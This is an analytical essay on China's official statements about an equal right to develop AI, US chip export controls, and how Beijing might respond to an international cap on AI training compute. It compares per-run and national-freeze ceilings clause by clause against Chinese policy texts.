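# China's Official Positions on the Right to Develop AI, and How Beijing Would Receive a Compute Ceiling

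## What a compute ceiling is, and who speaks for China

Since 2023 the Chinese government has said that every country has an equal right to develop artificial intelligence (AI), and that no country should use a technological lead to hold others back. President Xi Jinping announced this position in October 2023, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in English as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Over the same period, researchers who fear the most capable AI systems have drafted international agreements to slow or halt the growth of these systems, mostly by controlling the computing hardware they depend on.

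If states agreed to cap AI computing power at today's level, how would China respond, given its stated positions? Beijing appears to have said nothing in public about such a ceiling, so any answer is an inference. How reliable that inference is depends on what exactly the ceiling would limit and which Chinese statements count as the government's own.

### Compute, and why people propose to limit it

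Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Training, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, uses more compute than any other part of building one. Engineers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model and write it as a power of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much arithmetic. According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 16 H100s, data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 10^24 operations in a week would require 1,600 such chips, and 10^26 would require 160,000.

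AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle try to limit any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for preferring compute. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can withhold physical chips from a user, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Inspectors can count chips and operations. Finally, very few companies make the chips.

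*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposed AI agreements, notes that ASML of the Netherlands makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. None of these five companies is Chinese. A ceiling enforced through them would rely on the same choke points the United States already uses to restrict China, and Chinese negotiators would almost certainly notice.

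A limit on compute is also an imperfect limit on AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms and chips let developers do more with the same budget, and that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. They also list the concentration of power among the risks, a concern close to Beijing's complaint about technological monopolies.

### Two forms of ceiling

"Today's level" can mean two different things. A uniform per-run ceiling sets one limit on the training compute of any single model, the same for every country. The 2025 draft treaty, for example, bans any training run above 10^24 operations. It sets that limit slightly below what near-frontier models had needed by August 2025, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 3×10^24, for comparison. The ban would therefore limit new runs to less compute than some existing models used. A uniform ceiling at current levels would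 instead set the limit at the largest run anyone had completed by the day of signing. Developers below that limit could keep scaling up their training runs until they reached it.

A national freeze holds each country's total AI compute at its level on the day of the agreement. Suppose one country owns ten million AI chips that day and another owns one million. Each may replace old chips with equivalent ones but may not add to its total, so the treaty binds them to a ten-to-one ratio.

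The per-run form is the one people have drafted. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, the caps on training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and none of the eight freezes national totals. Two come closest by capping chip production, which would stop growth at the factory but leave existing chips with their owners. A freeze would also need a reliable initial count of chips, which does not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, and they conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of those chips have no known owner. Still, a freeze is what many people would understand by "stop where we are", and it is the version that conflicts most directly with a claim to equal rights.

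### The American lead and the chip export controls

The United States leads in compute by a wide margin. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of those 20.2 million chips to China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted what China may buy, with the stated aims of keeping the American lead and slowing China's development of rival capabilities.

The controls first covered advanced logic chips for AI and supercomputing, and the machinery for making them. An exporter needs a licence to sell either to China, and the "foreign direct product rule" can extend that requirement to goods that firms in other countries make with American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the cycle that followed. Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek used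 the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 Washington tightened the thresholds to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20. In December 2024 Washington extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. Close partners could buy AI chips freely, while China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. For most of the countries in between, the rule limited the total computing power that could go to each. In effect, one government had set national compute quotas for others. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but governments will remember it when anyone proposes national limits now.

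Policy then loosened unevenly. The administration required a licence for H20 sales to China in the spring of 2025, then approved sales in August in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, also in exchange for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

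The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. Officials now review each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips on its merits instead of presuming denial. Under the conditions for approval, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and sales may not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do exports to Chinese-owned companies' data centres in other countries.

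The Bureau's stated reasons also bear on how Beijing might hear any American proposal for a ceiling. It cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and said the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capability or supply. So even the relaxed policy is meant to keep China permanently behind. A national freeze would have the same result by treaty, whatever its sponsors intended.

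### How to weigh a Chinese source

Foreign reporting on "what China thinks" often relies on whoever spoke first. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a Guardian headline that said "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force, based on one editorial in the Global Times. The Global Times is owned by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but it is a commercial tabloid and does not speak for its parent.

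The usual corrective is to rank statements by institution. The most detailed version is in Godwin and Miller's *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, part of the US National Defense University's China Strategic Perspectives series. It gives three parallel rankings by authority, one each for leaders, official bodies and the People's Daily. The table below combines these and adds lower ranks. Its right-hand column is an inference, since Godwin and Miller ranked authority and did not measure promises.

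| Source | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|
| Speeches by the president or premier; government statements and initiatives | The leadership's settled line. Lower officials must repeat it, and a reversal would be visible |
| Remarks by Politburo members, vice-premiers and ministers | The same line, applied to the speaker's own field |
| Foreign ministry statements | A formal position on one matter |
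| Foreign ministry spokespersons' answers at briefings | A position on the record, with no promise of action |
| People's Daily editorials and "commentator" articles | The Party Central Committee's view, as argument and not as an undertaking |
| Global Times, ordinary Xinhua commentary, signed articles in any paper | Nothing |
| State-linked think tanks and individual scholars | Nothing |

No rank on this list creates a legal obligation, which would require a signed agreement. The rows are not in strict order of authority because they combine separate hierarchies. A People's Daily editorial, which is rare and issued in the name of the whole paper, carries more weight than a spokesperson's reply to a reporter. The 2023 Initiative belongs in the first row because Xi announced it himself.

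The ranking has its own weaknesses. Godwin and Miller built it to detect warnings of war, for instance by tracking how official language hardened before China attacked Vietnam in 1979, and AI diplomacy is seldom that hostile. Their volume also dates from the beginning of Xi's rule. The guides that agree on the ranking are not fully independent, because The China Project took its version from the same Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst. Experts also change how they classify sources. Michael Swaine, the scholar who popularised Miller's scheme, first described People's Daily articles under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" as quasi-authoritative and later demoted them to the upper end of the non-authoritative.

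The sources in the bottom rows are still useful. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that quick, unofficial commentary shows the limits of acceptable debate and the domestic pressure that the government is choosing to permit. In November 2026, for example, Global Times (2026) quoted Chen Jing, vice president of a Beijing research institute, as saying that the United States has the advantage in advanced chips. His remark commits nobody in government, but it shows that a Chinese analyst is allowed to concede the American lead in a Party-owned newspaper. Godwin and Miller count think tanks among the many bodies now trying to influence foreign policy, so a think-tank scholar who favours limits on AI may be reporting official thinking or trying to change it.

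### Why the Chinese wording matters

*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025) describes how the Party uses *tifa*, fixed phrases that convey policy decisions from the leadership to the officials who must implement them. Officials repeat a *tifa* word for word to show loyalty, and Party leaders hold that rephrasing it would change its meaning. A small change in wording can therefore mark a change in policy, and a striking phrase may only repeat one that is years old.

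In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' translation of the 2023 Initiative, countries are asked to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Wang traces a domestic formula, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, which he translates as an "integrated approach to development and security" and which Party leaders resisted before endorsing. Someone reading only the English can't tell whether the diplomats were repeating that formula or using another. The difference could matter for a compute ceiling, which would trade development for security.

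Godwin and Miller treat leaders' statements in Chinese state media as authoritative, both in the original and in official translation, because officials have vetted the wording. They advise more care with remarks that appear only in the foreign press.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Official texts carry the most authority, but their drafters wrote them for other purposes, and a general principle about equal rights does not show how a government would bargain over a specific compute limit. China's votes, signatures and refusals are stronger evidence than its speeches, though a state gives up almost nothing by signing a non-binding declaration.

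Chinese replies to real calls for slower AI are the most direct evidence of how Beijing would receive a compute ceiling. They are also the most likely to come from low-ranking sources, since state newspapers react within hours and the government may take days. Domestic plans and rules have money and legal force behind them, and directives from the Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, outrank every other instruction an official receives. But these documents show what Beijing does while no ceiling exists, which is a poor guide to what it would do if its main rival accepted one too.

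China's response to earlier international limits is the only record of how it behaved when a real cap was under negotiation. Those caps covered other technologies, and China was often a much weaker power when it faced them. Estimates of who owns how much compute can show how much a ceiling would restrict China, though the chip counts behind them have wide margins of error.

Beijing has been silent on a compute ceiling, but Party leaders could be discussing one now without any public document showing it. Wang explains that they argue over new formulas in internal channels and publish only after reaching at least the appearance of consensus.

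## What the official texts say

The Chinese government has set out its position on AI governance in a handful of texts that share much of their wording. The first was the 2023 Initiative, followed by a declaration in Shanghai in July 2024 and the Action Plan in July 2025. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping gave a long speech at an AI conference in Shanghai. The conference issued a Chair's Statement the same day, and Chinese ministries published two more plans, one on international cooperation and one on ethics. None of these texts mentions a ceiling on compute. Several clauses would help a diplomat refuse a ceiling, and fewer would help a diplomat accept it.

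### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a short preamble and eleven proposals.

Under the fourth proposal, all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Chinese diplomats usually use "social system" to refer to the difference between communist-led and capitalist countries. The clause therefore protects small and poor countries, and it also means that China should not have fewer rights because the Communist Party governs it.

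The official texts attach no quantity to the right to develop AI. Read narrowly, the right means that the same rules should apply to everyone, which a uniform per-run ceiling would satisfy. A broader reading is that each country should have a realistic chance of reaching what the leaders have already reached. The eleventh proposal's call for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance supports both readings. A national freeze would satisfy neither, because the number of chips a country could run would depend on how many it owned on the day of signing.

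The fourth proposal also opposes drawing "ideological lines" or forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the description closely fits US chip export controls, which Washington tightened that same month.

The clause gives China grounds to refuse a ceiling that the United States and its allies drafted among themselves and then enforced by withholding chips and chipmaking machines. The objection to exclusive groups would apply to that ceiling too. A ceiling that China had negotiated and signed would not be "unilateral," so the clause does not justify refusing every agreement.

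The fifth proposal covers safety. Beijing wants a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels, with different treatment for different tiers and categories, but the proposal contains no criteria for the tiers. Under this wording, a regulator could sort models by training compute or by what people use them for. The proposal also calls on "R&D entities", the organisations that build AI, to ensure that it "always remains under human control".

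The word "always" allows no exceptions. If researchers convinced Beijing that nobody could control models above a certain size, the sentence, taken literally, would mean that nobody should build them. The drafters probably meant something milder, because the rest of the sentence is about AI that people can explain, review, monitor and trace.

The Initiative calls for restraint in research and development only once, and only for military AI. Its third proposal says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take a prudent and responsible attitude to AI in the military field.

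The eleventh proposal calls for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and for richer countries to help them close the gap. China also supports discussions at the United Nations on an international institution "to govern AI". A compute ceiling would need a body like this to count chips and inspect data centres, but nothing in the proposal suggests powers that strong.

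On the day of the announcement, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reduced the eleven proposals to five core components. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) keeps the objection to ideological lines and exclusive groups, the risk-level testing and the help for developing countries. It omits the objection to monopolies and coercive measures and the sentence on human control, though it includes "controllable" in a list of desirable qualities. A summary this short has to leave things out, but the ministry seems to have most wanted reporters to notice its complaint about being shut out of AI.

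### Equal emphasis on development and security

The Initiative's phrase "equal emphasis on development and security" is not a translation of the Party's domestic formula, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*. China resubmitted the Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, and UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025) gives the Chinese wording as *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*. *Bingzhong* means giving two things equal weight, so the ministry's English is accurate. *Tongchou* means planning several things as one whole, which lets the planner decide how much of each to have.

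The domestic formula reached the international texts later. 每经网's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), the Chinese text of the July 2026 Chair's Statement as carried by a financial news site, uses *tongchou* for development and security. It uses a second verb for innovation and governance, and a third for national interests and global well-being. EIN Presswire's English version, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), uses "strike the right balance" for all three pairs. A Party official reading the Chinese would recognise the domestic formula, where readers of the English would notice a small move from emphasis to balance.

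The evidence that the switch is a signal is weak. Chinese diplomats used both formulas within eight months, apparently without seeing a conflict between them.

Neither formula gives security priority over development, and neither would settle an argument over a ceiling. If the two carry equal weight, a limit that sacrifices one for the other needs some compensation, such as better access to chips or help for poorer countries. Planning them together allows the leadership to accept a limit whenever it judges that the overall result is beneficial.

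### From principles to building

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) keeps the Initiative's language on equal rights, opportunities and rules and adds "without any form of discrimination". An unspecified "we" also expresses respect for "the right of all countries to independent development", which introduces a passage on AI strategies and laws suited to national conditions. The declaration makes the equality claim more material with an undertaking to promote "fair distribution of AI infrastructure".

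The Declaration does not define "fair", but it is hard to see how the word could describe a world in which one country owns most of the advanced AI chips, and a national freeze would make that distribution permanent. On safety, the Declaration keeps the system of testing by risk level and uses the phrase "human decision-making and supervision" where the Initiative refers to human control.

A year later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs focused mostly on AI development. Safety is the main subject of only one of its thirteen points, the tenth. The first three cover seizing AI's opportunities, encouraging innovation and spreading AI through industry, and include a call for "bold experimentation and exploration". Later points cover data, energy, technical standards, government use of AI and contact between companies and researchers in different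 countries.

Computing power first appears in the fourth point, which says countries should "speed up" the construction of clean power, networks, "intelligent computing power" and data centres, and should support the Global South in developing its own AI. This conflicts with a national freeze more directly than anything in the 2023 text, because a freeze would block the expansion itself, while an equal right to develop AI can be compatible with a limit that is the same for everyone.

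A uniform per-run ceiling would not affect most of that programme. Countries could still build data centres, and their companies could use them to run existing models for more people or to train more models below the limit. The fourth point also proposes a "unified computing power standard system". Engineers might one day reuse such a standard for verification, since inspectors would need common units for any ceiling, but the text lists it alongside infrastructure that works together across borders and does not mention verification.

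The plan's seventh point, on energy, favours low-power chips and efficient algorithms. Efficient algorithms would become more valuable under a compute ceiling because they would let developers build more capable systems without exceeding it, a weakness Sastry and colleagues warned of.

China's position on open source, the free release of software or models for others to use and change, became more ambitious and more careful. The Initiative called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. By 2025, China was aiming for cross-border open-source communities and platforms, with open sharing of technical documentation. But the fifth point also includes safety guidelines for those communities and a system for checking compliance, and it provides for the free flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". Chinese drafters had therefore accepted that some technology is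 too sensitive to share, but they did not specify which.

The tenth point, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, categorised and tiered management, and testing. It also calls for countries to share information about safety risks and prepare emergency responses, and for companies to meet security standards when they develop AI. These measures would be useful alongside a compute ceiling, but a government might also propose them instead of one, because developers could carry out all of them while their training runs kept growing.

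The eleventh point makes the UN the "main channel" for governance, as the 2024 Declaration did. It also backs the UN's new independent scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The twelfth says "leading countries in AI" should help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, data and mutual recognition of safety assessments.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

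The Action Plan drops the sentences beginning "We oppose", the claim to equal rights, the references to monopolies and coercive measures, and the request for military prudence. It replaces them with requests to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and to respect national sovereignty. It also drops the promise of constant human control, leaving the vaguer word "controllability". Instead of supporting discussion of an institution to govern AI, it supports a panel that studies AI and a forum that discusses it.

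Beijing did not drop its grievance or abandon its main safety commitment in 2025, although that year's Action Plan omits the first and weakens the second. China sent the original Initiative to the UN commission four months later, and in 2026 Xi returned to both human control and the things China opposes. The Action Plan may be softer partly because it was issued in the name of an international conference. But the 2024 Declaration is also written on behalf of a wider "we", and it kept the equal-rights language. A simpler explanation is that the drafters were listing projects for other countries to join, and including grievances would not have helped attract them.

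### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi had not attended the annual World AI Conference in person before. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, that he had made his fullest earlier remarks on AI in closed Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of those sessions. The state news agency Xinhua published this address in full, so it is the most authoritative of the texts since the Initiative and one of the most detailed.

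Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four "observations", on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. He put development first, calling AI a new engine of world economic growth and a "rare, historic opportunity", and valued China's core "smart economy" industries at no less than a trillion yuan. On safety at home, he said China would make sure that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability", which implies that China does not plan to stop developing AI.

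The best-known line came when Xi introduced WAICO, the new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also urged countries to help the Global South with capacity-building and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", which makes the claim to equality a moral and historical one. That phrase could easily be used against a treaty that fixed today's distribution of chips, since countries with almost no compute would have agreed to stay that way.

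Xi's warning about national security bears more closely on how Beijing would receive a proposal. In his second observation, he accepted safety as a goal, asking for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". But he also warned about governments that use security as a pretext, asking countries to stand together against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and against any state that puts its own security first.

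A specialist in China-Africa relations wrote for the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026) that observers widely took the line as criticism of American chip controls. An article in The Indian Express described a wider fear that governments will use legitimate safety concerns as a pretext for denying technology to others. Its example was the American company Anthropic, which had shut down two new models a month earlier after Washington directed it to suspend access for non-US nationals.

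If an American president proposed a ceiling on AI, Chinese officials would probably first ask whether it was another case of what Xi has criticized. The US government has given them reason to ask, because it has justified its chip rules by the need to stay technologically superior. They would find it harder to use Xi's words to dismiss a proposal that was based on a danger to everyone and came from a country with no lead to protect.

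Xi used his strongest language for the other side near the end, when he called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identified this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. In January he had raised it at a study session about future technologies in general. She also pointed to his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves as well as their misuse.

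Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community, which is much more concerned with machines that surpass and escape their makers. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's leading theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, seems to give human control a wider meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power.

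Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group read the speech a little more hopefully in the same collection. She writes that Chinese leaders used to mention safety in a perfunctory list near the end of a speech, but this time Xi gave it substantial attention. Lu links the change to China's progress in AI. In her account, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but as those models approach the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. If she is right about the cause, Beijing should become more interested in safety limits as the American lead shrinks, but China should also have more to lose by stopping.

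The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), treats the two themes differently. It keeps the warning about overstretched national security almost word for word, and it keeps human control. It omits the line about loss of control and the "solo performance." The account is condensed and leaves out many other sentences, so this is far from a retraction. But the ministry's editors evidently thought that diplomats and reporters did not need the line about loss of control, the most safety-minded sentence in the speech.

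### The other texts of 17 July 2026

A chair's statement is a host's unsigned summary of a meeting, and it commits China less than a speech by Xi does. The eighth of this statement's fifteen points comes closer than anything else in these texts to asking for slower work at the frontier. According to the Chinese version on 每经网, the world's leading AI companies should pursue research and development "with a prudent attitude" (in translation), fit large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. The stated reason is the threat that advanced AI poses to the computer networks behind finance, power, communications and transport.

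In 2023 China had asked for prudence only in military AI. Three years later it was also asking commercial developers for prudence, and it mentioned frontier models by name. The clause is weaker support for a ceiling because the Chinese verb is *tuijin*, to push forward, so China was asking the companies to advance carefully, not to stop. Most of the leading companies were also American, so China had little to lose by making the request.

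Other parts of the statement show that the conference wanted far more compute. In the fifth point, it recommended large AI computing clusters in regions rich in renewable energy. In the second, it called for a "token economy" built on large language models and AI agents. Tokens are the small units of text that such models process, and every use of these models and agents would consume computing power. A ceiling on compute per training run would not limit that use, but a freeze on each country's total compute would force countries to choose between running models and training new ones.

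The eleventh point again refers to equal rights, opportunities and rules, and gives the UN a "core role". The preamble calls for urgent action on "the uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power". The third point calls for encouraging open source "in a responsible manner" and respecting companies' own choices, which adds two qualifications to those of 2025. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China explained that some observers expect Chinese companies to release fewer models openly because frontier models are expensive to train, which makes it tempting to charge for them, and because stronger models are more dangerous to release. She took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not yet ready to give up open source.

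The National Development and Reform Commission (国家发改委), China's economic planning ministry, issued the cooperation plan with other departments. The Chinese text (国家发改委, 2026) consists of eight short "actions". The action on computing would connect computing facilities across borders, offer affordable computing services to developing countries, and build infrastructure that runs on green energy. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) translates that action's title as "promoting inclusive access to AI computing power".

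China is offering a service, so it could provide it from data centres on its own soil. It can now keep that promise by building more capacity, but under a national freeze, every hour of computing it lent abroad would be an hour less for its own companies. According to Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), the plan is in effect WAICO's list of tasks, although it never mentions the organisation. If so, a limit on total compute would also hinder an institution that Xi has publicly backed.

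Another of the eight actions, on safety, proposes joint mechanisms for safety governance, shared information about cybersecurity threats, cooperation in emergencies and research on making AI easier to interpret. In Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said the plan reflects a Chinese model of governance that balances development and security, which is apparently now standard praise for such documents.

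The ethics plan has a looser link to the state. The industry ministry and unnamed "relevant parties" guided its release, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). In Xinhua's summary, the plan calls on countries to act "in light of their national conditions" on ethics throughout an AI system's life, tiered risk prevention and rules that can adapt quickly. That wording lets each government decide how far to go, whereas a compute ceiling would hold them all to the same limit.

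### The search for a pause, a cap or a threshold

Neither the texts from 2023 to 2026 nor the summary of the ethics plan contains a pause, a moratorium, a compute cap, a limit on model size or a capability level at which development should stop. A few phrases look like limits only when read out of context.

The Action Plan says countries should "lower the thresholds of technological innovation and application", meaning barriers to entry. The Chair's Statement uses the usual Chinese word for such a barrier, *menkan*, in the same sense when it calls for a lower threshold for international cooperation. The "gradual approach" in the Initiative refers to making international rules. The Action Plan's advice to avoid "redundant investment and resource waste" is about efficiency, and the point before it calls for more data centres.

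Two clauses do describe limits of a kind. The ninth point of the Chair's Statement calls for clear boundaries on what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) may decide and do. This restricts a system's permissions, not its abilities. The proposals for tiered management, which recur from 2023 onwards, could in principle include a top tier of models that nobody may build, but no text describes such a tier.

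None of the texts rejects a pause or a cap. They object to monopolies, coercion, exclusive groups and inflated claims of national security. In them, China never insists on a right to unlimited computing power or denies that a dangerous model should stay unbuilt. Drafters of texts like these want as many countries as possible to agree, so they tend to leave out anything contentious, and their silence is weak evidence of either hostility or interest. But that silence does mean Beijing could respond to a proposal without retracting anything.

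### Clauses for and against a ceiling

| Text | Would support an objection | Would support a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Equal rights to develop AI; opposition to monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | AI always under human control; testing by risk level |
| 2024 Declaration | Fair distribution of AI infrastructure; right to independent development | Human decision-making and supervision |
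| 2025 Action Plan | Faster construction of computing power and data centres | Timely risk assessment; tiered management |
| Xi's 2026 speech | No "solo performance"; no "overstretching" of national security | Measures to forestall loss of control |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | Action on uneven resources; large computing clusters | Prudent research by leading companies; safe deployment of frontier models |
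| 2026 cooperation plan | Computing services for developing countries | Joint mechanisms for safety governance |

The clauses in the middle column contain two separate objections. The first is about unequal treatment, and a rule that held every developer to the same limit would largely address it. A critic could still use the phrase "equal opportunities" to complain that the leaders had trained their largest models before the rule existed. The second objection is that the world needs more computing power. It applies to any freeze on total computing power, even a fairly negotiated one, but hardly at all to a limit on single training runs.

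Most of the clauses in the right-hand column name a goal or a procedure. A Chinese official who wanted to refuse a freeze could quote the texts as they stand, but one who wanted to accept a ceiling would have to add the premise that above some amount of training compute, people can no longer be sure of controlling the result. China's leaders have not asserted that in any of these documents. But they have twice committed themselves to human control "always", in the Initiative and in Xi's speech, and anyone who accepted the premise could accurately cite those commitments in support of a ceiling.

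### What such texts can show

Declarations are good evidence of priorities. Over three years, safety rose from one of eleven proposals to one of Xi's four observations, and the demand for more computing power also grew. Declarations are also fair evidence of red lines. Xi's government has objected at the highest level to exclusion by a technological leader, first in 2023 and again in 2026, so it would resist a ceiling that looked like exclusion, whatever the ceiling's merits.

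Beijing would receive a proposed compute ceiling better if the proposal called for equal rules, worked through the UN, included help for the Global South and gave human control as its purpose, because Chinese officials already use these terms. Presenting the ceiling as a way to preserve American security would conflict directly with Xi's warning.

Principles this general don't show how a government will act when they conflict with its interests. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model with Taiwanese government data and traditional Chinese characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. China's texts call for respect for cultural diversity in AI, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

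The official texts also don't indicate what China would accept in exchange for changing its position. If Washington offered to lift its chip export controls in return for a uniform per-run ceiling, China would gain the supply chain without coercive measures that it has asked for since 2023, but its developers would have to stop at the size of the largest existing model. Whether that would be enough depends on how much Chinese leaders value the chips, how soon they expect to do without them, and how dangerous they think the next models will be. The texts don't estimate any of these, and "equal emphasis" on development and security is a way to avoid saying which should take priority when they conflict.

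## The right to development as an argument against limits

China's AI texts avoid ranking development and security against each other, but Beijing's older writing on human rights puts development first. A Chinese diplomat could draw on that older doctrine, which cites a declaration that most UN members voted for in 1986, to refuse a compute ceiling on principle.

### The 1986 declaration

*Declaration on the Right to Development*, which Subedi wrote for the UN in 2021 as an introduction to the declaration, credits the Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye with first proposing a right to development. It also traces the right to the 1970s campaign for a New International Economic Order, in which poorer states demanded fairer terms from richer ones.

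The UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to one. The United States voted against it, and Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained.

Article 1 gives the right to "every human person and all peoples", who may take part in development, contribute to it and enjoy it. States mostly have duties. They must cooperate to remove obstacles to development and, under Article 4, help developing countries develop faster. Subedi thinks the text can also be read as giving rights to states, since Article 2 refers to their "right and the duty" to make national development policies. But he finds that the text as a whole makes the state the main holder of duties.

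The Declaration is not legally binding, and Subedi notes that scholars and governments still dispute what it requires. Many later UN texts have reaffirmed the right, including the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, when the United States again recorded its opposition to the right. Most UN members would therefore be receptive to an argument from this right, but the United States, whose agreement a ceiling would need most, would have very little sympathy for it.

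### How Beijing adapted the right

China's State Council Information Office issued a white paper, *The Right to Development* (2016), for the Declaration's thirtieth anniversary. The white paper quotes Article 1 with approval and then changes the doctrine in two ways.

One change concerns who holds the right. The white paper gives it to each individual and also to "the country, the nation and the entire population". A notice on the website of China's State Council (2016) went further, describing the paper as about "the country's right to pursue its development". This wording suits an argument between governments over chips much better than the UN's "peoples".

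The white paper also departs from the 1986 text by ranking rights. It calls subsistence and development "the primary, basic human rights" and makes development a precondition for the rest, including civil and political rights. The 1986 text calls for equal attention to all human rights, and its preamble rules out using some rights to justify denying others.

The white paper also says that China led the world in invention for centuries, fell behind after the Industrial Revolution, and then lost the conditions for development to foreign invasion between 1840 and 1949. Xi's 2026 phrase about a "new historical injustice in AI" fits that account. Chinese officials would probably see a national freeze the same way, as a second industrial revolution closed off before China had caught up.

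Two other passages matter for a ceiling. The government asked for equality of "rights, opportunities and rules" in international economic cooperation, the same three it later claimed for AI in the 2023 Initiative. So the AI claim extends an older one about the world economy and was not invented for the dispute over chips. The government also wrote that neither development nor the realisation of the right to it has an end, which is hard to reconcile with any permanent limit.

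AI was part of the doctrine by 2021, when Xi presented the Global Development Initiative, a programme for development cooperation, at the UN. *Letter dated 22 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2021) circulated the initiative's concept paper to member states. The paper calls development "the master key to all problems" and a prerequisite for peace and human rights. It lists AI, big data and 5G as fields for cooperation that could help developing countries skip stages that richer countries went through. It also includes a request for technology transfer, but no complaint about the United States.

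### "Technological hegemony"

That complaint developed in the foreign ministry's replies to American trade restrictions. On 8 October 2022, the day after Washington announced its chip export controls, the spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing such measures to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, the ministry's English transcript). Reuters (2022) translated the phrase as "technological hegemony", which became the common translation. In January 2023, Mao called American limits on the telecoms company Huawei "blatant technological hegemony" and accused Washington of "over-stretching the concept of national security" (Fortune, 2023).

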